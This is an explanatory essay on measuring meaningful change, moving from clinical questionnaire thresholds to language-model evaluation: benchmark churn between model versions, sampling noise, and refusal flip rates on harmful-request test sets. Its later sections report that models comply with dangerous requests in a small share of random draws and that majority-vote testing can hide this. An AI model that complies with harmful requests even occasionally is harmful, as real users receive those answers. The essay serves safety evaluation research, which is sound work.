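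### The US regulator's position

Drug companies often want to show that a treatment makes patients feel or function better, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to judge whether the benefit is meaningful. Its most detailed advice on this is the last of four guidance documents, a draft from April 2023. The third, *Patient-Focused Drug Development* (FDA, 2025), is final but leaves meaningful treatment effects to the fourth. The fourth was still a draft in April 2026, according to *Update on FDA's COA Qualification Program, ISTAND Program, and Patient-Focused Drug Development*, a presentation by agency officials (Reasner, Sekar and Bent, 2026).

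The draft recommends using several anchors. A good anchor covers the same symptom or ability as the questionnaire, is easy for patients to understand, and has evidence that a one-step change on it matters to them. Rules based on the spread of scores can help show how much measurements vary, but the FDA considers them insufficient on their own because they leave out the patient's view.

Companies are supposed to choose a range of plausible thresholds before the trial, and to widen the range if the anchors disagree or are only weakly related to the scores. If the trial classifies each patient as improved or not, they have to pick one threshold in advance. The draft acknowledges that any threshold will be wrong for some patients, because patients differ in how large a change has to be to matter to them.

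The draft also describes a method that attaches meanings to scores rather than to changes in scores. In its example, a mobility score of 40 corresponds to "much difficulty" climbing a flight of stairs and a score of 60 to "little difficulty". Nobody has to judge how much they have changed, but someone still has to decide whether moving from one description to the other matters.

### One patient or the average of many

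Importance thresholds have two uses that are easy to confuse. A doctor can use one to judge whether a single patient has improved enough to matter, and researchers running a drug trial can use one to judge whether the average results of two groups differ enough to matter.

Measurement error is much less of a problem for averages. *Minimally important change and smallest detectable change of the OSTRC questionnaire*, a study of injured runners, gives a formula for the smallest detectable change in a group's average, which is the smallest detectable change for an individual divided by the square root of the number of people. In the shoulder study, the individual figure was 11.8 points, so for the average of 50 patients it would be 1.7. An average improvement of 4.4 points would be easy to detect in that group, but the same improvement in one patient would be well within the measurement error.

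The size of change that matters to a patient does not shrink in this way. Comparing an average change with a threshold meant for individuals can also mislead in both directions. Suppose the threshold is 10 points, and a drug gives one patient in five a gain of 20 points and does nothing for the rest. The average gain is only 4 points, even though a fifth of the patients passed the threshold. Now suppose that everyone on another drug gains 12 points and everyone on a placebo gains 9. All the treated patients pass the threshold, but the drug added only 3 points to their gain.

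In one example from the FDA's draft, plausible thresholds range from 3 to 5 points, and the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference between two treatments lies above 5. The FDA would take this as strong evidence that most patients would find the average effect meaningful. It also suggests plotting the individual changes in each group with the thresholds marked, which would reveal a drug that helps only a minority.

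### Where anchors go wrong

A patient who says "slightly better" has to remember how they felt at the last visit, perhaps months ago. The FDA warns about poor recall and about "present state bias", in which the answer depends more on how patients feel now than on how much they have changed. Someone who felt fine at both visits might say "much better" because they feel fine now.

Lee et al. and Rendas-Baum et al. asked patients to rate their current state at each visit, which avoids relying on their memory. But the change is then the difference between two ratings, each with its own error, and a single question is usually less reliable than a full questionnaire.

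Weak correlation between the anchor and the score changes is a more serious problem than the usual minimum of about 0.30 suggests. At a correlation of 0.30, the anchor accounts for only about 9% of the variation in score changes. If an anchor were unrelated to the scores, the patients who said "slightly better" would be a random sample of the study's patients, and the mean-change method would return the average change of all patients. A weak anchor therefore pulls the threshold toward that average, which is likely to make it too high in a trial of a very effective drug and too low in a study where few people improved. That may be why Peipert and colleagues worry about anchor methods setting thresholds too low, while Rendas-Baum and colleagues cite simulations in which the mean-change method often set them too high.

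Thresholds may also depend on patients' initial scores. In the shoulder study, the cutoff was 7.7 points for patients with high initial disability scores and 4.4 for those with low ones. People with severe disability may need a bigger improvement before they notice it. But the FDA cautions that splitting patients by their first score can create a difference that isn't real. Regression to the mean makes unchanged patients in the high group look improved, which raises the cutoff. With only 50 patients, chance could also have produced much of the gap.

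A threshold for improvement may not work for deterioration. The FDA treats using the same threshold for both as an assumption to check. It can't be checked with the arthritis study or the shoulder study, because Rendas-Baum and colleagues estimated thresholds only for improvement, and the shoulder researchers excluded patients who said they had got worse.

### When the threshold is smaller than the error

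The shoulder study's importance threshold was 4.4 points, but its smallest detectable change was 11.8. An 8-point improvement in a patient's score would matter if it were real, but it could easily be noise. In the arthritis study, the smallest reliable change at 95% confidence also exceeds the anchor threshold on four of the survey's eight scales, including social functioning and general health.

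Peipert and colleagues describe two earlier proposals for dealing with this. Kemmler and co-workers would raise any smaller anchor threshold to one standard deviation, which in their analysis always exceeded the smallest statistically significant change. By the usual formula, this holds at 95% confidence only if the questionnaire's reliability is above about 0.87. Raising the threshold also overrides what patients said. In the shoulder study, one standard deviation is roughly 14 points, so someone who felt clearly better after a 10-point improvement would no longer count as improved.

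Terwee and co-workers replied that researchers should use questionnaires reliable enough for the detectable change to be no larger than the important one. This keeps the patients' judgment intact and is the better solution in principle, but it can be hard to achieve. The DASH already had a reliability of 0.91 in the shoulder study, and reducing its smallest detectable change from 11.8 to 4.4 points would require a reliability of about 0.99. Averaging repeated measurements would also work, but each patient would have to complete the questionnaire eight times before treatment and eight times after, with independent errors. People remember their answers, so this is not realistic in a clinic.

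As a compromise, Peipert and colleagues propose that researchers estimate importance thresholds from anchors as usual, then discard any that fall below the smallest reliable change. Researchers could make this lower bound less strict by accepting a higher risk of a chance result. For the DASH, the bound is 11.8 points at the usual 5% error rate, about 6.0 at 32% and about 4.1 at 50%. Of these three rates, only 50% would allow researchers to keep the anchor threshold of 4.4.

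At that setting, about a quarter of unchanged patients would appear to improve by chance, and another quarter to get worse. Even at the anchor threshold, measurement error alone would make about 23% of unchanged patients look improved. This could explain much of the 31% false positive rate in the shoulder study.

Peipert and colleagues recommend stricter thresholds for decisions about individuals and consider lenient ones more suitable for large studies that count how many patients improved. In such counts, they expect chance improvements mistaken for real ones to roughly balance the real improvements that are missed. But if very few patients really improve, chance improvements outnumber missed ones, and the count will be too high. Comparing a treated group with an untreated one helps, because chance improvements occur in both. A doctor with one patient has no such comparison, and a lenient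 threshold makes it easier to mistake noise for recovery.

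## Applying the index to benchmark questions

In April 2026, Cacioli applied the reliable change index to individual exam questions, using repeated draws. Cacioli registered the hypotheses before collecting data and knew of no earlier work that had used clinical change measures to compare model versions.

### The question as the patient

In this adaptation, each question takes the place of a patient and the update takes the place of therapy. A question's score is the share of its ten sampled answers that are correct.

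The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions with ten options. Cacioli took 500 each from physics, law, psychology and economics, and gave all 2,000 to two pairs of small open-weight models. One pair was Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, a minor update. The other was Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, successive generations of Alibaba's model family. Each model answered each question ten times at temperature 0.7, for a total of 80,000 draws.

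Calculating the index also requires a reliability estimate. Cacioli randomly split each question's ten draws into two groups of five, calculated the share of correct answers in each group, and correlated the two sets of shares across questions. Five draws are noisier than ten, so the standard Spearman-Brown formula converts the correlation r between halves into 2r / (1 + r), the estimated reliability of all ten. Over 1,000 random splits, the median reliability was 0.973 for Llama 3, 0.966 for Llama 3.1, 0.988 for Qwen 2.5 and 0.996 for Qwen 3, which few questionnaires match.

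The rest follows the clinical recipe, except that each version has its own standard error of measurement. For the two Llama models these are 0.058 and 0.062:

standard error of the difference = √(0.058² + 0.062²) = 0.085

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a threshold of 0.167, compared with 0.107 for the Qwen pair. Scores based on ten draws move in steps of 0.1, so under both thresholds a difference of one answer in ten counts as noise and a difference of two or more counts as a reliable change.

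### Small net gains, large movements

Cacioli set aside the questions that both versions always got right or both always got wrong (1,048 for Llama and 1,348 for Qwen) and used the index to classify the rest.

| | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 37.0% to 38.6% | 44.9% to 47.7% |
| Questions classified | 952 | 652 |
| Reliably improved | 33.7% | 46.9% |
| No reliable change | 37.9% | 14.1% |
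| Reliably deteriorated | 28.4% | 39.0% |

On this reading, each small gain in accuracy was the net result of hundreds of questions moving in opposite directions. Many of these shifts were large, with a median of nine answers in ten among the Qwen 3 questions that counted as changed. Llama 3.1 got worse overall in physics, where it improved on about two questions for every three that it got worse on. Qwen 3 got worse overall in law, where it improved on four questions for every five that it got worse on. Both models gained in the other three subjects.

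The exclusions removed only questions with no observed change, so they raised the percentages without adding any changed questions. Out of the same 2,000 questions, 560 changed for Qwen and 591 for Llama, but these were 85.9% and 62.1% of the classified questions. Cacioli took the higher percentage for Qwen as support for the idea that a new generation changes more than a minor update. Large shifts are better evidence for that idea, since about 470 questions moved by at least four answers in ten for Qwen, against about 300 for Llama.

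For the Llama pair, Cacioli also compared the index with greedy decoding on 1,997 of the questions. The greedy answer switched between right and wrong on 329 questions, and the index classed 425 as reliably changed, but only 246 questions were on both lists. Greedy decoding therefore missed 179 (42%) of the index's changes. Cacioli also writes that greedy decoding falsely flagged 25% of unchanged questions, but 25% is the share of greedy flags that fell on questions the index classed as unchanged (83 of 329). Greedy decoding flagged about 5% of the unchanged questions (83 of 1,572).

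Nobody knows on which questions the model's behavior truly changed, so neither percentage is an error rate. The two methods also examine different output distributions, so their results can differ without either being wrong.

### One error for every question

The index gives every question in a pair the same standard error, although a question that a model gets right half the time is far noisier than one it always gets right.

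Mixing questions that a model answers consistently with ones it doesn't makes the inconsistent ones look more precisely measured than they are. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions that a model gets right half the time. With ten draws per question, the standard error of measurement is 0.158, and a reliable change would have to exceed 0.44. Now add 300 questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong. These contribute no error, so the average error variance falls to a quarter, the standard error halves, and the threshold drops to 0.22, even though the first 100 questions are as noisy as before.

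This is also why the reliability figures were so high. Most questions are either very easy or very hard, so ten draws are enough to tell the two groups apart. The high figures are not evidence that ten draws measure any particular question well.

The table shows false alarm rates for a single question, calculated with elementary probability. These are how often two batches of ten independent draws from an unchanged model would differ by at least two or at least three correct answers.

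| True chance of a correct answer | Two or more answers apart | Three or more answers apart |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 0.8% | under 0.1% |
| 5% or 95% | 11% | 1% |
| 10% or 90% | 24% | 6% |
| 20% or 80% | 39% | 16% |
| 50% | 50% | 26% |

A rule meant to be wrong 5% of the time is therefore wrong half the time on the most uncertain questions. Cacioli suggests that three draws are enough because reliability reaches about 0.90, but this suggestion has the same flaw. At a true rate of 50%, two batches of three draws from the same model differ by at least two answers 22% of the time.

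The study's own figures allow a rough estimate of how much noise there was in total. Cacioli reports that the reliability of a single draw was 0.780 for Llama 3. Each answer is either right or wrong, so at 37.0% accuracy its variance across the benchmark is 0.37 × 0.63 = 0.233. The unreliable 22% of that, about 0.051, is variation between draws on the same question. The same calculation for Llama 3.1 gives 0.063. Averaging ten draws divides both by ten:

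standard error of the difference = √((0.051 + 0.063) / 10) = 0.107

That is an average over all 2,000 questions, more than half of which showed no variation. Over the 952 classified questions, the same amount of noise gives a standard error of about 0.155. The thresholds would be 0.21 for the whole benchmark and 0.30 for the classified questions, compared with the published 0.167. The published standard errors are consistent with a calculation that combined the reliability of all 2,000 questions with the narrower spread of scores among the 952. If they were calculated that way, the mistake is the same one that produced so many false alarms in Evans's simulation.

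The same mix-up probably explains why the paper contains two totals of changed questions for Llama. The shares in the results table add up to 62.1% of 952, or 591 questions. But Cacioli also reports that 44.7% of the classified questions and 21.3% of the full benchmark changed, and both percentages come to 426 questions. A threshold of 0.167 flags a difference of two answers, while 0.21 requires three. For Qwen, the same recalculation gives a threshold of about 0.12 for the whole benchmark, which still flags a difference of two answers, and the paper's figures for Qwen all give a total of 560.

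Cacioli also found that none of the Llama questions with initial scores of 0.2 or less had deteriorated, and none with scores of 0.8 or more had improved. Under a three-answer rule this had to happen, since a score of 0.2 cannot fall by 0.3 and a score of 0.8 cannot rise by 0.3. Cacioli attributes the pattern to regression toward the middle of the range, but these limits explain much of it.

### Whether a single error is conservative

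Cacioli acknowledges that using a single error for all questions is a simplification, and suggests that a model built for counts of right and wrong answers would work better. But Cacioli argues that the simplification is conservative, because an analysis with separate errors for questions of different difficulty found even more reliable change.

That result may come from the formula. Grouping questions by initial accuracy shrinks the standard deviation within each group, which also shrinks the standard error of measurement. For questions with initial scores from 0 to 0.2, the standard deviation cannot exceed 0.1. With the overall reliability of 0.973, the standard error would be at most 0.016, but the real error for a question with a 10% success rate is 0.095. A smaller standard error lowers the threshold, so more questions are flagged whether or not anything has changed.

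Recalculating the reliability within each group would avoid that mismatch, but the lowest group would still consist largely of questions that the model always gets wrong, and these would lower its average error too. In the middle group, a correct calculation should raise the threshold to around 0.44 and remove many flags. Finding more reliable change after grouping is therefore a reason to suspect the group errors, and it doesn't show that the original errors were too large.

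Uneven noise across prompts can also produce patterns that look like real effects. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning on math and code problems, withdraws one of its earlier arguments. It had treated overlap between the prompts that changed in two training runs as evidence that a small effect was real. But unstable prompts are the most likely to show a difference even when nothing has changed, so two noisy comparisons will tend to pick out the same ones. The test of subjects in Cacioli's study has a related weakness. It compared the shares of improved, unchanged and deteriorated questions, so a subject with more uncertain questions could stand out because of noise alone.

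### What the permutation check tested

Cacioli checked the counts against chance with 1,000 "block-level permutations", which shuffle the labels showing which version produced which answers. In 95% of the shuffles, Llama had no more than 229 improvements and Qwen no more than 299. The limits for deteriorations were the same. Llama's observed counts of 321 improvements and 270 deteriorations both exceeded the limit, as did Qwen's 306 improvements, but Qwen's 254 deteriorations did not.

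The word "block" suggests that each question's ten draws stayed together and only the labels on the two blocks were swapped. If so, a question that went from two correct answers to nine could only become one that went from nine to two. The difference changes sign but keeps its size, so the question counts as changed in every shuffle. With N changed questions, the number of improvements then behaves like the number of heads in N coin tosses, and its 95th percentile is about

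N/2 + 1.645 × √N / 2

For N = 560 this gives 299, exactly the published limit for Qwen. For N = 426 it gives 230, which differs by one from the published limit for Llama, and 1,000 random shuffles could easily produce that difference. For N = 591 it would give about 315. Checking the study's code could confirm or refute this reconstruction from the published numbers, but two such close matches are unlikely to be a coincidence.

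*Measured or Real?* (2026) describes a diagnostic that randomly flips the sign of the gap between two models on each item, which makes the true average gap zero. It can help test whether one model is better overall, but it cannot show whether behavior on individual questions changed, because it takes the size of every observed difference as given.

Read this way, Cacioli's check tests whether gains and losses are balanced. The Llama comparison also sets counts from the 591 changed questions against a limit calculated from the smaller total of 426. Among those 426 there were 220 improvements and 206 deteriorations, both within the limit of 229. Staying within the limit isn't evidence that the changes were noise, because an update that turned 280 questions from always wrong to always right, and another 280 from always right to always wrong, would also stay within the limit for 560 changes.

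The check therefore casts doubt on changes that were probably real. Cacioli observed 254 deteriorations by the two-answer rule, whereas two batches from an unchanged Qwen 2.5 would show at most about 70, by the same kind of estimate as before.

In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) used a permutation to simulate noise. They compared three commercial models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, drawing 50 answers per question from each. For each question, they pooled the 100 answers from two versions and randomly split them into two groups of 50. Because this shuffled individual answers, a difference between the versions could shrink or disappear. They then repeated their whole classification on the shuffled answers, and it flagged no questions in at least 95% of the shuffles.

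### What survives

The two-answer rule flags too many questions, but noise cannot explain most of the large shifts. About 300 Llama questions moved by four answers or more. Llama 3.1, the noisier of the two versions, varies between draws about as much as it would if 500 questions had a true success rate of 50% and the rest always gave the same result. Each of those 500 questions would have a 12% chance of moving by four or more answers between two batches, so about 60 would do so. Any other spread of success rates with the same total variation would produce fewer. For Qwen, noise could produce at most about 25 such shifts, and Cacioli observed about 470.

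Sheng and Lu tested the same two updates on 3,000 MMLU-Pro questions. Instead of sampling answers, they took the option each model scored highest. Llama 3 answered 951 questions correctly, and Llama 3.1 got 277 of those wrong. Qwen 3 got 365 wrong out of the 1,245 that its predecessor had answered correctly. Given the changes in overall accuracy, about 260 questions must have gone from wrong to right for Llama and about 430 for Qwen. Churn was therefore about 18% and 26% of all questions, close to Cacioli's full-benchmark figures of 21% and 28%. These results do not confirm the size of Cacioli's changes, because a small shift in probability can switch the top answer. But they do show that both updates produced gains and losses that sampling noise cannot explain.

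Two-way change also occurs in other models. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examined 1,707 comparisons between language models and compressed copies that store their weights less precisely. Median churn was 12.0%, while the median change in accuracy was 2.2 percentage points.

Larger models also improve on some questions and get worse on others after an update. Xu and Wu counted a question as reliably changed only if it passed a statistical test designed for counts and its success rate had moved by at least 20 percentage points. Across three updates and three benchmarks, 12% to 24% of questions met both criteria, and every combination of update and benchmark included changes in both directions. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, the average score on a set of hard competition math problems rose by 7.3 points, but 6% of the problems got reliably worse. Some of the flagged questions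 may still be false alarms, since the statistical correction was designed only to limit these to about 5% of the total.

Those shares come from benchmarks that Xu and Wu picked for being neither too easy nor too hard for the models. In a trial of 30 MMLU-Pro questions, only two had a success rate between 10% and 90% for at least one of the three models. Testing these models on Cacioli's benchmark would have meant mostly sampling questions whose answers never vary, which would make a pooled error even more misleading than it was for the small models.

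Comparing single answers again missed many changes. Of 457 reliable changes, one random draw from each version showed a change in the right direction for 207, no change for 232, and a change in the wrong direction for 18. Unlike Cacioli's comparison with greedy decoding, this comparison used the same settings for the single draws as for the full batches.

### Comparing a model with itself

The pooled error is an estimate of how far two batches of answers from an unchanged model will differ. A tester can measure this difference directly by drawing a second batch of ten answers per question from Llama 3 and running the whole procedure, including the exclusions, as if the second batch had come from an update. Every flag is then a false alarm, because the model hasn't changed.

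Based on the noise estimate above, Cacioli's two-answer rule would probably flag between 200 and 280 of the 2,000 questions in such a test. The tester could raise the threshold until the number of false alarms was tolerable, then apply it to the real update. Doing the same with Llama 3.1 would be wise, because the new version may be noisier than the old one. A second batch from one model adds 20,000 draws to the 40,000 that each pair already required.

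Cacioli's data could have provided the false alarm rate for batches of five without further sampling. Each random split of ten draws into two groups of five compares a model with itself, so the rate is the share of questions that differ between the halves. Cacioli used the splits only to calculate a correlation.

The second batch needs new random seeds. Cacioli set each draw's seed from the question's number and the draw's position, so rerunning the same program on the same model would largely reproduce the same answers and make the noise look like zero. Both versions in each pair also used the same seeds, which could have made their random choices partly alike and the noise between versions smaller than for independent draws. A same-model comparison with new seeds would not capture that reduction, so testers should also use different seeds for the two versions.

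*Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) used a similar method on people. It estimated measurement error from how much the scores of people in a control group varied from one conversation to the next, then used that estimate to judge whether each participant had improved. The control group shows how much scores vary without the training, much as a second batch shows how much a model's answers vary without an update.

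Shuffling answers between versions, as Xu and Wu did, avoids the extra draws but estimates noise less accurately when the model's behavior on a question has really changed. Suppose the old model got a question wrong ten times out of ten and the new one got it right every time. The pooled answers are half right and half wrong, so about two thirds of random splits into two groups of ten would differ by at least two correct answers. Shuffling would therefore indicate a lot of noise, even though neither model's results varied.

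Testers can't borrow a noise level from someone else's study, because noise varies with the test and judge. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports how often results changed when the same hosted models were tested repeatedly. With one test and judge, the median was 2.8% of items. With another test, whose judge was sensitive to where it drew the line between right and wrong, the median was 25%. A churn of 10% would therefore be striking in the first case but unremarkable in the second. The same method also identified one hosted model whose results had changed on 33.6% of items over two months, when resampling would explain only 2.0%.

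Noise differs between models too. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026), results flipped between two runs on 5.4% of model-and-question combinations, with rates from 0% to 10.9% for individual models. With only two runs, a temporary service problem during one of them would look like ordinary randomness. Running more than two batches, with samples from the versions interleaved in time, would help distinguish service problems from randomness.

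Even greedy decoding needs a baseline, because results can still vary between runs. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, ran three models ten times at temperature zero on 150 tasks that required calling software tools. Between 0.7% and 2.7% of the tasks had at least one result that differed from the others. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) reports that changing only the date in the models' instructions switched a median of 6.6% of answers between right and wrong. Changing only the number of prompts the software processed together switched 4.2%, so most of the date's apparent effect was the kind of instability that any rerun might produce.

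A same-model comparison over a whole benchmark calibrates only the average false alarm rate, and the false alarms will be concentrated on the uncertain questions. If Cacioli had required a difference of three answers, an unchanged Llama 3 would have triggered false alarms on at most about 5% of the 2,000 questions. For a question it gets right half the time, the rate would have been 26%. A tester who cares about one particular prompt therefore needs repeated batches from that prompt.

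## Why random sampling breaks the analogy with a patient's score

Sampling one prompt repeatedly gives a good estimate of how much the model's answers vary, but a compliance rate still differs from a patient's questionnaire score in why it varies. The patient's score varies partly because the questionnaire is an imperfect instrument, while the model's answers vary because the software picks tokens at random, as it also does when the public uses the model.

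### Which clinical assumptions hold

In classical test theory, a person's true score is their average over endless repeats of a test, assuming that they remember nothing from one repeat to the next (*Item Response Theory*, 2021). *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics’ Greatest Accomplishment* mentions that the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld imagined brainwashing someone between tests. In *Rejoinder*, Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021) call such repeats a "thought model" that nobody can try out on human beings. A tester can run them on a language model by sending the prompt again in a new conversation.

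If a draw scores 1 for compliance and 0 for anything else, the true score is the compliance rate p, and each draw has an exact error:

score of one draw = p + error

The error is 1 − p when the model complies, which happens with probability p, and −p when it does not. These errors average to zero at every value of p, as the theory requires, so they are also uncorrelated with true scores across prompts. Errors in different draws are unrelated as long as each draw has its own random seed and its own conversation. The true score also stays constant for a downloaded checkpoint run under fixed conditions, but it may change for a hosted model, because a company can alter the model without changing its name.

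The reliable change index also assumes that the error is the same size for everyone, which isn't true of compliance rates. Classical test theory doesn't require this assumption. *Bias and precision in true‐score estimation* explains that the theory allows the spread of scores to differ from person to person, and that a smaller spread means a more precise measurement.

Errors also don't follow a bell curve when rates are low and draws are few. If the true compliance rate is 5%, about 60% of ten-draw batches contain no compliant responses and give an estimate of 0%, which is 5 points too low. The other batches give estimates of 10% or more, which are at least 5 points too high.

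Apart from these two assumptions, the theory fits a language model better than it fits a person, but the interpretation of the error does not hold for a model.

### Randomness as part of the behavior

If a patient misreads a question on a depression questionnaire and scores three points too high, the patient is no more depressed than before. The error is only in the score, so a clinician is right to want to correct for it.

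Suppose a model complies with a dangerous request in 5% of draws. When a tester draws compliance, the error under the formula is 95 percentage points, but the response contains the same instructions that a user would have received. If 10,000 people each send the request once, about 500 of them will get an answer. Those answers are as much the model's real behavior as the refusals are, so it would be wrong to describe the model as "a refuser with some noise".

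Patients also vary from day to day, so some of the variation treated as error in a questionnaire score reflects real changes in how they feel. Someone who feels desperate one day in twenty has a problem that an average score may hide. But a patient's score also contains errors unrelated to the patient's condition, such as those from a misread question. The closest equivalent in a model's draws is a judge mislabeling a response. With a perfect judge, all the variation between draws would be real variation in the model's behavior.

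According to *Position* (2025), most AI evaluations implicitly assume classical test theory, with random errors that do not depend on ability. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* describes sampling randomness as the closest analogue of test-retest error and notes that averaging over repeated trials can reduce it. Averaging makes the estimate more precise, with a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points for 1,000 draws at a true rate of 5%, but it does not make the model's behavior any less random. The next user still has a 1 in 20 chance of getting the instructions.

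### What happens to the index

The formula for a draw's variance lets a tester calculate the error for each prompt, without borrowing a standard deviation and a reliability from a group. With K draws from each version and compliance rates p₁ and p₂,

standard error of the difference = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/K + p₂(1 − p₂)/K )

Suppose an unchanged model has a compliance rate of 2% on one prompt and 50% on another, and a tester samples each prompt 100 times per version. The smallest reliable change is about 4 points for the first prompt and 14 for the second. A standard error pooled across both prompts would put the threshold at about 10 points for each, so a rise from 2% to 10% on the first prompt would count as noise. Sijtsma and Pfadt criticize pooled errors in tests for people for the same reason.

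Taking more draws creates a different problem, because the error shrinks toward zero. At a compliance rate of 5%, the smallest reliable change is 6 percentage points with 100 draws per version, 1.9 with 1,000, 0.6 with 10,000 and 0.06 with a million. Training changes a model's weights, so it almost always changes the probability of compliance slightly. With enough draws, nearly every prompt would therefore show a reliable change after nearly any update.

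In principle the same is true of patients, but nobody can give a patient the same questionnaire 10,000 times. This practical limit keeps the clinical threshold large enough that a change exceeding it is at least sometimes of interest. For a model, the threshold depends mostly on how many samples the tester is willing to pay for.

Reliability also depends on the temperature the tester chooses, even when the model's weights stay the same. Suppose that at temperature 1, half the prompts in a set have a compliance rate of 30% and the other half have a rate of 70%. Suppose also that only two first tokens are possible, and that the first token determines whether the model complies. A ten-draw score then has a reliability of 0.66. At temperature 0.5, the compliance rates become about 16% and 84%, and the reliability rises to 0.90. At temperature zero, the rates become 0% and 100%, and the reliability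 is 1.

A quiet room makes a hearing test more precise without changing the patient's hearing. Lowering the temperature, however, changed the compliance rates themselves, so the tester gets a more precise measurement of a different quantity. Cacioli therefore presents the benchmark results as conditional on temperature 0.7 and warns that another temperature could change both the reliability and the classifications.

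Temperature does not affect all models in the same way. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on ordinary instruction data and tested them on 440 unsafe requests. The Llama versions complied more often on average at temperature 0.7 than at zero, but temperature made no discernible difference for the Mistral versions.

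The index doesn't work under greedy decoding. If the software always takes the most probable token and nothing else varies, all ten draws give the same response, so p is either 0 or 1 and p(1 − p) is zero. A flip from refusal to compliance is then a change of 1 divided by an error of 0, so every flip counts as reliable. For prompts that did not flip, the index is zero divided by zero.

When the greedy answer flips, the verdict that the behavior changed is correct in a narrow sense, since the two checkpoints give different greedy answers. But a flip doesn't measure the size of the change, and the error is zero only in theory, because greedy answers vary in practice.

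### How often refusals flip

Larsen measured this variation in a study first published in December 2025 and revised in October 2026. The study used 876 harmful requests from two public test sets, 491 from AdvBench and 385 from HarmBench, without the strings of odd characters that attackers sometimes add. Four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered each prompt at four temperatures, with five random seeds at each, giving 20 responses per prompt from each model and 70,080 in total. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance.

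Larsen counts a prompt as flipping if its responses do not all get the same label. Over all 20 responses, between 18% and 28% of prompts flipped, depending on the model. The table shows the flip rates when only the seed varied.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 7.8% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% | 13.9% |
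| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% | 16.8% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% | 19.4% |

A flip rate depends on the model, the number of draws, and how responses are labeled. If each draw has a 5% chance of getting an unusual label, a prompt has about a 23% chance of flipping in five draws and a 64% chance in twenty. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average flip rate over all 20 responses fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. The lower figure is the relevant one if the compliance rate includes only full compliance.

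The share of unstable prompts varied by topic. Larsen sorted the prompts into topics by keyword and classed a prompt as unstable if its most common label covered less than 80% of the responses. By this rule, 89% of the 112 requests about copyrighted material were unstable, compared with 22% of the requests about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. It is debatable whether reciting a song lyric is harmful, and the models' answers varied accordingly. A tester who cares mainly about weapons or self-harm may see fewer flips than the headline figures suggest.

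Even at temperature 0, the average flip rate was 40% of the rate at temperature 1. Some of these flips came from the judge, Claude. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to each of 154 prompts, and Claude still gave mixed labels for nine of those prompts. If Claude were equally inconsistent on the other prompts, it could account for about 50 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips. Llama gave five identical responses to each of 643 prompts, and Claude gave mixed labels for only one, so most of Llama's roughly 45 flips probably came from differences in the responses. Claude ran at its default temperature of 1, which probably made its labels less consistent than they could have been.

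Larsen also used Llama 3.1 and a different judge to study how many draws a tester needs. Larsen compared the label from a single draw with the most common label among the prompt's five responses at the same temperature. The two matched 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen recommends at least three draws per prompt, with more at higher temperatures, and suggests majority votes for high-stakes decisions.

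This advice brings back the clinical assumption in the form least suited to safety testing, because a majority vote treats the minority of answers as error. If a model complies 5% of the time and the tester draws three answers, the majority label is refusal more than 99% of the time, and the tester sees no compliance 86% of the time. The vote would be "correct" by Larsen's standard, even though one in twenty users who sent the prompt would get the harmful answer.

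### Why greedy answers vary

Computers store a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. A language model performs billions of additions to produce one token.

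If the numbers were always added in the same order, the results would not vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, explains why the order changes. Servers process several users' requests together as a batch, and the low-level routines that run on the graphics chip, called kernels, add numbers in whatever order is fastest for that batch size. The server would give the same results if it received exactly the same set of requests again, but each user's answer depends on how busy the server is, which looks random to that user.

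The company asked a large Qwen 3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the company replaced the kernels with versions that add in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same.

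Rounding can change a greedy token only if the top two candidates are nearly tied. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026), a small Qwen model processed the same text alone and in a batch of 32. The most probable token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps. At all 62, the scores of the top two tokens differed by less than 0.05, so one was at most about 5% more probable than the other.

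The number format has a large effect on these changes. In a second comparison, on another chip, the most probable token changed at 45 steps with the 16-bit format float16, at 320 steps with bfloat16, which keeps fewer digits, and at no steps with 32-bit numbers. A tester can also miss the problem, because at some text lengths the software happened to use the same order of additions for every batch size. A model with no variation at 512 tokens could vary at 384.

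One changed token alters everything that follows it, so long answers often diverge. In the same research, more than half of the greedy answers to grade-school math problems differed in at least one token between the two batch sizes. A refusal usually begins within the first few tokens, so there are fewer points where a near tie could change the outcome.

In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) ran three small models at temperature zero and found that changing the batch conditions altered 0.51% of labels on safety prompts. But when Kadadekar read 63 apparent flips, only 17 were real changes in behavior. Most of the others were artifacts of the automatic scoring, such as a reworded refusal counted as a flip. The corrected rate was about 0.16%. Across 15 models, automatic scoring gave flip rates from 0% to 2.39%, with 159 flips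 toward refusal and 81 toward compliance.

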